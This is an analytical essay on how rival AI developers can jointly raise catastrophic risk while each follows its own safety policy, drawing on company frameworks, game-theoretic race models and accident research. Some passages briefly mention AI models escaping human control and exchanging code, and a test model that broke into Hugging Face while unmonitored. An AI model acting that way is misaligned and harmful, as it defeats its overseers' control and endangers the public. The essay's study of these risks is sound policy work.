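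The argument that rivals already pose the risk doesn't apply to accidents, because the harm grows with the number of people exposed. Suppose a rival's model has 10 million users and gives dangerous medical advice to one in 100,000, endangering 100 people. If a company with 90 million users drops to the same standard, it endangers 900 more. The rival's model didn't endanger those 900 people, because they weren't using it.

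Loss of control is similar. GovAI notes that if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model could double the probability. The models might also amplify each other's harmful behavior or exchange code if they escaped. The five-developer example fits this type of risk most naturally because each developer's system can fail by itself. If failures are independent, four developers at 1% each create a total risk of 3.94%, and a fifth raises it to 4.90%. The fifth developer's marginal risk is 0.96 percentage points, almost as large as its absolute risk, so measuring marginal risk correctly would give it little reason to relax its safeguards.

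GovAI's brief analyzes policy texts and has not been peer reviewed. It reports no case in which a company lowered its safeguards on these grounds. Its argument about accidents and loss of control doesn't need such a case, because it follows from how the harm arises. It is harder to say how much total misuse risk would rise, because that depends on how attackers choose their tools.

### Twelve steps of 10%

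A company can also calculate the risk correctly and still contribute to its steady rise. GovAI describes two ways this could happen: one company might abandon its safeguards and prompt the others to follow quickly, or many companies might each accept a small increase, so that the total climbs unnoticed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep" from the same practice.

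Suppose total risk begins at 1% a year, and every company follows the rule that a new model is acceptable if it raises the current total by no more than a tenth. The first release raises the total to 1.1%. The second company measures from that new total and raises it to 1.21%. After twelve such releases, the total is 1% × 1.1¹², or about 3.1%, so the risk has more than tripled even though every company followed the rule.

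If the acceptable level is 2%, the eighth release raises the total above it, from 1.95% to 2.14%, even though it follows the same rule as the previous seven. The permitted increases also grow with the total. The first release adds 0.1 percentage points and the twelfth adds nearly 0.29, but both companies can truthfully report an increase of 10%.

A fixed baseline would stop this. If every company had to keep the total within 10% of the original 1%, it could never exceed 1.1%. Anthropic takes a similar approach in one part of its current policy. To decide whether a model could replace the scarce experts needed for a new biological weapon, Anthropic suggests comparing it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so rivals' later releases don't make that threshold harder to reach. The drawback of a fixed baseline is that the first company to release can use up the entire allowance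 before a more careful company arrives. Somebody would have to decide how to divide the allowance, and no company can do that alone.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival only partly protects against erosion. Suppose four developers each run a risk of 0.2% and a fifth, careless one runs 1%. If the risks are independent, the total is 1.8%. If the four relax to 0.9% each, they are still more protective than the fifth, but the total rises to 4.5%. OpenAI's other condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, should prevent this. But a company would first have to decide how large an increase is meaningful, and GovAI finds that the frameworks do not explain how companies make such assessments.

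### Anthropic's version 3

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its plans regardless of what its rivals do. It thinks the recommendations would keep catastrophic risk reliably low if the whole industry followed them, but it does not commit to following them alone.

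Anthropic's own plans nearly match its recommendations for some dangers, but they diverge for more capable models. It expects to keep meeting its recommendation for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. For models that could help make novel weapons, it recommends that even well-funded attackers should be unlikely to misuse a model or steal its weights. That probably requires security close to Level 4 on the research institute RAND's scale, a level meant to stop theft by states. Anthropic's own plan for such models is to apply its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting these threats.

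The gap between what Anthropic recommends for developers and what it plans to do itself is wider at the threshold for automated research, where AI can do or greatly speed up the work of leading research teams. Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that no insider, including the chief executive, could use such a system to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do security research, keep comprehensive logs of AI development, test its models' alignment and safeguards, and publish a report with at least one outside reviewer. It could carry out all of these plans without meeting the standard it believes safety requires.

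Anthropic says it gave up its earlier commitment because of the danger that a careful developer would pause while careless ones set the pace. In the July 2026 version of the policy, it adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Acting early may be prudent, since a company under pressure might write a worse policy in a hurry. But it also means that nobody has yet seen how the new procedure works in the conditions it was designed for.

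### Going ahead when total risk is high

Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. In each report, the company must assess the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if their marginal risk is small.

Anthropic has further duties if it concludes that systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing. It must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group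 of trustees, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

Once the required people have signed, the company may proceed, and the procedure sets no level of total risk at which they must refuse. A developer could therefore write in its report that the industry is too dangerous, obtain the signatures, and release its next model while fully complying with its policy. That is close to collective overshoot by design, although the report would at least make the overshoot public.

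In a footnote, Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own risks are relatively lower in light of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Rivals' risks are mostly unavoidable for a single company. But if all five developers in the example adopt the procedure, each treats the 3.94% from the other four as given and asks only whether its own 0.96 points are justified. As a group, they then treat the entire 4.9% as unavoidable, although they could avoid all of it by acting together.

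The policy also has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them can require Anthropic to delay. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match or exceed their overall safety. Under a third commitment, if a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

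These commitments leave a large gap between them. Neither duty to delay applies if several companies are close together and just one of them is careless, or if Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it leaves those decisions to its own judgment.

Matching competitors does not limit the total risk, even when all of them are careful. Suppose each of the five developers can make a strong argument that its system is contained, with a remaining risk of 1%. Each complies by matching the others, yet the total risk is still 4.9%. The commitment regulates how Anthropic compares with its rivals but does not account for the number of rivals.

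These terms may soon matter more. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a share-listing document on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research, basing this on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold. The policy defines "highly capable" by this threshold, so the company may soon have to decide which of the appendix's cases applies, though it may change the terms first. Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic is considering an update to keep people in charge of developing such systems.

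### The defense of version 3 and its critics

In its announcement of the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) argued that the old policy had partly worked, because it had pushed the company to build better filters against weapons requests and had encouraged competitors to adopt similar frameworks. The company had also hoped that models reaching a threshold would convince others of the danger, but the test results were too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had appeared.

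Anthropic also pointed to slow government action and to safeguards that no company can build alone. RAND describes its highest security standard, Level 5, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to guarantee compliance, but it argued that this would defeat the policy's purpose.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI researchers Williams and Freund give the new policy a mixed verdict. They report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, considers its biggest change to be the move away from implied promises to pause, and that he sees little prospect of sufficient regulation. They also relay the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

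Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3 but became more positive. They worry that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have sent a strong signal, whereas a report that justifies deployment despite finding the risk too high would not cause the same reaction. Other companies may also copy the weaker commitments without adopting the reports. They also argue that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if collective action is the core problem.

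However, they note that the old commitment had always been conditional because of its escape clause, and that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. They compare three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third because they think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company won't keep.

That comparison is fair only if pausing is a bad option. Anthropic believes it is, because a company that falls behind loses its ability to do safety research and influence others. Anthropic may be right if its work makes its rivals' models safer by more than its own models add to the risk. But that is a factual claim Anthropic has an interest in believing, and version 3 does not require anyone outside the company to confirm it. Each of the five developers could make the same claim about itself, and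 if all of them keep building models for this reason, at least some are likely to be wrong.

Some critics remain unconvinced. thezvi reports that Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, included version 3 in a list of criticisms because it abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of costly steps the company had taken for safety, including delaying its Mythos model.

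A later decision supports Amodei's side. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to better protect its weights and improve its alignment standards, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. Amodei said the delay was a precaution and that no incident had prompted it. So a company can slow down without a binding commitment. But it can also choose to end a voluntary delay, and other developers can't plan around one as they could around a firm commitment.

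In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) begins to answer the complaint about regulation by proposing principles for AI legislation. Amodei also argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. That is hard to reconcile with treating rivals' risks as unavoidable, except as a description of what one company can do before such laws exist.

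### How far companies keep to their policies

The puzzle's premise is that every developer does only what its policy allows. The best evidence on whether they do is limited and comes from the companies themselves.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and listed four shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had changed some tests of autonomy without updating the policy, though one reading of the policy required an update. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the safety margin the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk.

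The company responded partly by changing the rules. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests were worse, and acknowledged in the policy that it could not yet predict safety margins with confidence. Safety regulators recommend rewriting unworkable procedures, so this was not unreasonable. But in most workplaces, the people who break a rule can't rewrite it. A company that writes its own policy may remove a requirement it cannot meet and then be in compliance.

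Anthropic removed one threshold in this way in 2026. Its old policy required a detailed case for safety once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic did publish a report on that model's sabotage risk, and the timing doesn't prove that it wanted to escape the requirement. Still, an observer who checked only whether Anthropic was following its policy would have missed the change.

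OpenAI's record is harder to classify. Constantin reports that the company underestimated the abilities of the unreleased model that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, and so was not running its new monitoring on that model. If no rule required the monitoring, this was a mistake rather than a violation. In February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project did allege a violation, saying that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this. Such disputes matter more now that some laws require companies to publish a framework and follow it.

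Vague policies are also easy to comply with. One critic argues in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the 2025 version was not much of a commitment because it said so little about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. Anthropic promises an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer would check whether the board had approved a report that relied on marginal risk, but not whether the board should have approved it.

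Companies sometimes do more than they promised. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met one goal nearly three months early by building an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic both set that goal and judged whether it had been met. The few known lapses are mostly small or disputed, which suggests that companies follow much of what they write. This does not mean the risk is small, because the same policies allow companies to go ahead when it is not.

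## Why competition raises the total without a breach

The five-developer example doesn't explain why a company that fears a catastrophe would set its limit at 1% when 0.4% each would keep the industry within its limit. Competition is one possible explanation. A developer that cuts its risk to 0.4% while the others stay at 1% lowers the total only from 4.9% to 4.3%, and if the extra caution slows it down, it alone falls behind.

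Economists and philosophers have modeled this problem mathematically. The developers in these models understand the risk, act in their own interest and break no rules, yet they often end up with more risk than any of them would choose for the group. Results differ between models on whether more competitors, better information or a greater danger makes the outcome worse, mostly because their assumptions differ.

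### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

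Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on the hostility between the teams, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, either can gain by cutting its level to 0.79. The cut raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 51%. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.8 to the team, since the AI works 80% of the time, so the extra chance of winning is worth 0.008. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. The other team has the same incentive, and each team can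 gain by cutting further until both reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal.

In general, with n teams, enmity e and maximum capability μ, each team chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1 (complete safety).

At a safety level of 0.5, half of these races end in disaster, and each team has a 25% chance of winning with an AI that works. If both teams chose complete safety, each would still win half the time, and the AI would always work. Competition therefore halves each team's chance of success, but neither team can improve its own chance by being more careful alone.

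The formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster when the maximum capability is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every row. When teams know nothing about capability, this happens because a team that would win only one race in five rarely suffers from its own lack of caution, so it loses less by cutting safety. Reducing hostility between teams lowers the risk, and in one case removes it entirely.

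More surprisingly, information about each other's capabilities can lead developers to take fewer precautions, especially when the race is close. Suppose everyone knows the leader's capability is 0.3 above the runner-up's, and the enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win by choosing just under 0.2, and it would prefer a 20% chance of success to a rival's victory. The leader therefore has to cut its level to 0.3, where the runner-up could catch up only by taking no precautions.

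Adding teams makes the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more to winning than cutting corners on safety. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

These results are sensitive to how bad each team considers a rival's success and to the maximum capability a team can have, and the paper doesn't estimate either for real companies. Suppose five teams know nothing about capability and each considers a rival's success a tenth as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 0.1). With a maximum capability of 1, they all choose complete safety. With a maximum of 0.1, dropping all precautions adds ten times as much to a team's score as the best possible luck with capability, and the probability of disaster is 80%. A company whose leaders expect to die in an AI catastrophe presumably has an enmity well below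 1, but whether that is low enough depends on how much speed the company can gain by dropping precautions.

The model also differs from the five-developer example in that only the winning team can cause a disaster. Competition raises the risk that team takes, whereas in the example all five developers' risks count toward the total.

### Why the stricter company relaxes

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a competition in which every developer finishes its product. The paper begins with the Second World War, when physicists in both the American and the German nuclear programs worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. If a bomb of a certain size could do that, it wouldn't matter who built it. In the model, each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, and the danger point is likewise the same for everyone, though nobody knows where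 it is. If the loosest developer passes it, all of them suffer the catastrophe. Otherwise, they compete for a prize, which a looser technology is more likely to win.

In any pure-strategy equilibrium of this model, all developers choose the same level of restriction. In such an equilibrium, each developer makes one definite choice instead of leaving it to chance, and none can gain by changing its choice alone. A developer that is stricter than the loosest one can relax to the same level without adding any risk, because the loosest developer already determines whether a catastrophe happens. Relaxing can only improve its chance of winning. The company clauses that let a developer relax when a rival already poses the risk are based on this reasoning, which is correct in this model.

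The developer that most wants to win determines how strict the others can be. The others may fear a catastrophe much more, but if they adopt stricter limits, they fall behind without making anyone safer. An observer would see several companies with identical restrictions and couldn't tell which company had determined them.

In the paper's numerical example, the risk depends heavily on how much of a competitive advantage looser restrictions give. Suppose the probability of catastrophe rises in proportion to looseness, and each of two developers values winning a tenth as much as it fears a catastrophe. If being 10% looser than the rival improves a developer's odds of winning by a third, the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is 6.7%. If being 10% looser multiplies those odds by about 17, the probability in that equilibrium is 42%. It is also always an equilibrium for every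 developer to use the loosest possible restrictions, because one developer can't reduce the risk by being stricter alone.

Neither developer wants even the 6.7% risk, because each expects to lose more from the catastrophe than it gains from the chance of winning. If both had stayed at the loosest level that is completely safe, each would have had an even chance of the prize at no risk.

In this example, adding competitors lowers the risk. With five developers, the two probabilities fall to 4.5% and 32%. Relaxing safety slightly is less likely to win the prize against four rivals than against one, but a catastrophe is just as bad for the developer that causes it. Polborn shows that the risk is highest with two developers, as long as no developer values winning more than it fears a catastrophe.

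This result depends on all developers sharing the same danger point. A fifth developer at the same level of restriction adds no risk of its own, as in the earlier case where all five developers fail together or not at all. If each could also cause a separate accident, the fifth would add to the total risk, and the benefit of having more rivals could disappear. The stricter company would also have less reason to relax, because relaxing would then create new risk.

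### Racing for a prize with negative value

In both of these models, safety reduces speed or strength but requires no money. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead studies firms that must divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they compete to be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. When the same pool of resources is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe.

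When the number of firms passes a critical point, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for each firm, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

Joining a race to build AGI can be rational even for a firm that would prefer nobody built it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI has a 60% chance of bringing a gain of 10 to the firm that builds it and a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 20. The winner's expected result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, so every firm would prefer that nobody built it. But if four rivals will build it regardless, a fifth firm that stays out still faces a 40% chance of losing 20, an expected result of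 −8. If it joins, it has a one-in-five chance of winning, and its expected result improves to −6.8. Joining would still be better than staying out if it raised the chance of catastrophe to 45%.

This could explain why some executives warn about the danger of AI while spending billions to develop it. The warnings may be sincere, since a firm in this position would benefit from a rule that slowed everyone. But a company that exaggerated the danger to attract attention or keep competitors out would behave the same way, so the behavior is weak evidence that companies are in this position.

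### Whether one company's restraint slows the others

According to the University of Chicago, if one firm in the model credibly commits to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. A voluntary delay like Anthropic's would probably be less convincing and so have less effect.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that rivals may also respond by speeding up. In this model, each lab that survives keeps its remaining business, and the winner also gets a commercial prize. When one of several equally matched labs slows down slightly, its rivals slow down only if the prize is large enough relative to the value of each lab's remaining business. The prize must be worth more than three times that value with three labs, and more than fifteen times with five. In the main three-lab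 case, rivals respond only partially to a larger slowdown, so the industry gets much less safety than if the same rule bound everyone.

Gan also separates two reasons why labs move too fast. A catastrophe would destroy every lab's business, but each lab considers only its own loss. Each also wants to reach the prize before its rivals. In a scenario with three labs, the two reasons together produce a much higher risk than either does alone:

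| What affects the labs' choices | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Each ignores its rivals' losses and competes for the prize | 75% |
| Each counts the full danger of its own research but competes for the prize | 33% |
| Each ignores its rivals' losses, but speed doesn't help to win the prize | 12% |
| All follow the common pace that is best for them as a group | 6% |

At the common pace, the labs would take 69 months instead of 18 to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. That pace maximizes the labs' own joint value and gives no weight to anyone else's losses. So even the labs would be better off with a total risk of 6% than with one of 75%.

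The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the model would reproduce the assumed pace, so these figures don't measure how dangerous the real race is. The model is useful for comparing causes, though even that comparison depends partly on the assumptions. In the model, requiring more safety work also achieves less than one might expect. If every lab devoted 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the labs would respond by raising the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 54%.

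### When firms can watch each other

Companies adjust their speed as circumstances change. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to race. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which a rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. The model has two cutoffs for the risk of racing:

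- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. Both earn more by racing together than by keeping pace with safety research, even allowing for the risk.
- Between this cutoff and (1 − g)α, either racing or restraint can last. Both firms prefer restraint, but a firm that expects its rival to race regardless does better by racing too.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint can last and unconditional racing can't, because even a firm whose rival always races gains by slowing down for a while.

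The middle range is (1 − g)β wide, so it exists only because each firm loses when its rival progresses. It is also the only range where competition leaves both firms with a risk that neither wants. Below it, the firms get what they want, and any objection has to come from people who bear the risk without sharing the profits. That may be the more worrying case, since the firms would have no reason of their own to ask for a common rule.

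In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain, because a leader can reduce the danger by pausing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for two identical players. Both face the same catastrophe, so the risk cancels out when each decides whether to move first, and increasing it deters neither. That reasoning holds only if a player faces the same danger whether or not it waits.

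If firms learn about each other's progress only after a delay, restraint becomes harder to sustain at intermediate levels of risk, because a firm that secretly races can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, information increased the danger because teams made a single choice and could use what they knew only to decide how many corners to cut. Companies that repeatedly revise their plans are closer to the firms that watch each other, so openness about unreleased models could help, provided that each company can respond to what it sees.

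*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. It argues that racing carries serious dangers for the racer, that its benefits may be smaller than they appear, and that one side's decision to race makes the other more likely to race. If this is right, some of the pressure to race comes from companies and governments misjudging their own interests.

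### People in a laboratory race

The models assume perfectly rational players. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. Online participants were paired and played rival technology companies. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved it forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, and tied players split the prize.

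A winner who had always chosen unsafe development then faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game. The chance was half as large for a winner who had chosen it half the time. Players who lost the race did not face this risk.

The researchers found no significant difference in how safely people played when the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%, although they had expected safer play at 90%. A player's general willingness to take risks didn't predict unsafe choices either. In a further, unplanned analysis of 338 participants, the rival's behavior mattered more. When the players were level and a participant had just chosen safe development, an unsafe choice by the rival in the same round nearly doubled the participant's odds of choosing unsafe development next.

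The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In some circumstances, participants made more unsafe choices when they were behind, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. The pattern could reverse after a participant's own unsafe choice. Unsafe development also paid more in every round whatever the rival did, so participants had a reason to prefer it even if they didn't fear falling behind.

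The experiment gives some support to the idea that one company's risk-taking encourages another's, but it provides little evidence about collective overshoot, because no player could cause a disaster for the other. A company that would share a catastrophe with everyone has less reason to hold back than a player who bears the whole loss. On the other hand, real companies have much more to lose than a payment for an online game, and they can negotiate, hire experts and ask governments for rules. A closer test would let any one player's choice put everyone's earnings at risk, then let the players try to agree on a limit.

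### Five well-meaning judgments

The number of developers matters even without competition. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who want only what is best for everyone, where any one of them can take a step that affects all the others. If each acts on their own judgment, someone will take the step more often than is good for the group. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

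Suppose five developers could each release the same dangerous type of model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. All five want to avoid harm, and none cares about profit or being first. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. With ten developers, it is 65%. The risk rises even though no developer has become less careful, because the model is released if even one of them wrongly judges it safe.

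As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone on their own judgment. One way to apply it would be to release the model only if at least three of the five developers judged it safe, which would reduce the chance of a wrong release from 41% to 0.9%. This improvement depends on the developers judging independently. If all five relied on the same flawed test, the chance would be 10% with or without a vote.

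Competition would make the curse worse if it biased developers' judgments. If the hope of profit raised each developer's chance of wrongly judging the model safe from 10% to 20%, the chance that at least one of them would release it would rise from 41% to 67%.

### Which of these cases involve errors

The unilateralist's curse works through ordinary errors. A developer that releases a dangerous model because it believed the model was safe has made a mistake in Reason's sense, and the more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them makes such a mistake. The curse is therefore a form of honest miscalculation rather than collective overshoot, which requires every developer to have estimated its own risk correctly.

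The race models assume that the teams estimate the risk correctly. In the two-team race, each team knows that a safety level of 0.5 gives the winner's AI a 50% chance of causing a disaster. Each still chooses that level because no other level would leave it better off while its rival chooses 0.5, even though both would prefer a race in which everyone was careful. Neither team breaks a rule, since no rule sets a minimum safety level. Better testing would help the well-meaning developers but not these teams, which already know the danger.

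In the middle range described by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm still makes an error if it races because it wrongly expects its rival to race. But if both firms race because each expects the other to, their expectations are correct and neither has made an error, even though both would have preferred the restraint they could have sustained with different expectations.

Competition can push a company to violate its own policy. But because companies can rewrite their policies, they can also loosen them one after another without a violation, much as the developers in Polborn's model choose their restrictions freely.

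## Accidents in which each participant acted within local limits

One branch of safety science explains accidents without looking for a rule-breaker. It owes much to Jens Rasmussen, an engineer who studied hazardous industries for decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. He began with control systems for process plants, but accident records led him to study the operators, then their managers, and finally the laws that influence managers. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he argued that organizations under competitive pressure tend to drift towards accidents even when each decision looks sensible to the person making it.

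Rasmussen distrusted explanations based on broken rules because people break rules all the time. People who write instructions can't foresee every condition, and they usually write as if the worker had no other task. Civil servants can even strike by following all their rules. So after an accident, investigators can easily find someone who broke a formal rule by doing what everyone normally did. In Rasmussen's view, preventing that act would have achieved little, because some other ordinary variation in someone's behavior would very likely have set off the accident later.

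### Drift towards the boundary of safe operation

Rasmussen pictured all the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the work costs so much that the company fails; beyond the second, the workload is more than people will accept; and beyond the third, the work is unsafe. People have a lot of freedom between these boundaries and try small variations from day to day, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of molecules in a gas.

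The variations add up to a drift because managers push for lower costs and workers find easier ways to do things. Both pressures move the work away from the limits of acceptable cost and workload, and so towards the limit of safety. A safety campaign counters the drift only while it lasts. A wider safety margin may not last either, since people adapt and use up the extra room.

Hazardous industries rely on several layers of defence, which makes the drift hard to notice. Suppose a ferry has three independent defences against sailing in a dangerous state, and each fails on one trip in a hundred. All three fail together on one trip in a million. If one department drops its defence to save time, the risk rises to one trip in 10,000. A ferry that makes a thousand trips a year would then sail for ten years, on average, before both remaining defences failed on the same trip, so the change would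 look harmless. If another department drops a second defence for the same reason, the ferry sails in a dangerous state on one trip in a hundred.

Rasmussen concluded that the boundary of safe behavior for one person depends on what other people are doing. The same is true in the five-developer example, where the acceptable total risk is 2% a year. If four developers each run a risk of 0.2%, the fifth can run about 1.2% without exceeding that total. If those four each move to 0.5%, the fifth developer's safe limit falls to nearly zero, although it has done nothing differently and may not know what the others have done.

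### The Zeebrugge ferry disaster

Rasmussen's main case was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987 with her bow doors open, flooded and capsized. The disaster killed 193 people, according to *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, a page by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch. The government created the branch as a result of the inquiry into the disaster.

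Rasmussen traced the capsize to decisions by people in different places and at different times:

- **Ship design:** The designers analyzed the ship's stability, but the shipyard later added equipment that made her heavier.
- **Cargo and passengers:** Truck companies routinely sent overweight loads, and the people who managed passengers let too many aboard.
- **Harbour design:** The berth at Zeebrugge differed from the one at Calais, so the crew had to dock differently.
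- **Scheduling:** Operations managers moved the ship to the Zeebrugge route and put her crew under time pressure.
- **Operation:** The crew worked from the company's standing orders, the captain's plans and their own habits, some of which were unsafe.

The extra weight made the ship less stable. The berth's ramp couldn't reach the upper vehicle deck at high tide, so the crew took on ballast water to lower the bow, and the ship left with her bow still low. A harbour designer who knew nothing about this ferry had no reason to expect that. The manager who changed the route was thinking about the timetable, and the captain was thinking about leaving on time. Rasmussen argues that none of them could see the whole situation during an ordinary working day.

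Several of those involved were nonetheless at fault. The assistant bosun, who was supposed to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer didn't make sure they were closed, and the captain sailed without checking. Mr Justice Sheen's formal investigation found all three seriously negligent and also blamed the company, whose managers had refused to pay for warning lights on the bridge. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ferry Owners Take Blame for Disaster, Admit Errors*, the company's lawyer told the inquiry that it took full responsibility and attributed the disaster to "avoidable human error both afloat and ashore".

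Zeebrugge is therefore an imperfect example of people acting within their limits. Overweight trucks and excess passengers also breached limits. The designers of the ship and the berths have the best claim to have done their jobs properly, yet their decisions still helped make the capsize possible.

### Practical drift and the Black Hawk shootdown

After the Gulf War, an American-led coalition protected Kurdish refugees in northern Iraq by closing the airspace above them to Iraqi aircraft. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in this no-fly zone. All 26 people aboard died, according to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the GAO, the US Congress's investigative office. The weather was clear, and an Air Force radar plane (AWACS) was supposed to control both flights.

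Scott Snook, an army officer with a doctorate in organizational behavior, attributes the accident to "practical drift" in his book *Friendly Fire*. He defines this as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". A unit adapts a procedure to suit its own work, the new way succeeds, and people forget that other units still expect the old one. The mismatch goes unnoticed while the units work separately, but can be disastrous when they suddenly depend on each other.

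*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, describes several practices that fit this pattern. One controller aboard the AWACS handled aircraft on their way to the zone, and another handled those inside it. The helicopters usually stayed close to the border, and handing them over twice for a short visit was probably too much trouble, so the first controller kept control of them. Written orders required fighters to sweep the zone before any other allied aircraft entered. The helicopters had an official exception because they often flew to a town just inside the zone, but nobody told the fighter pilots.

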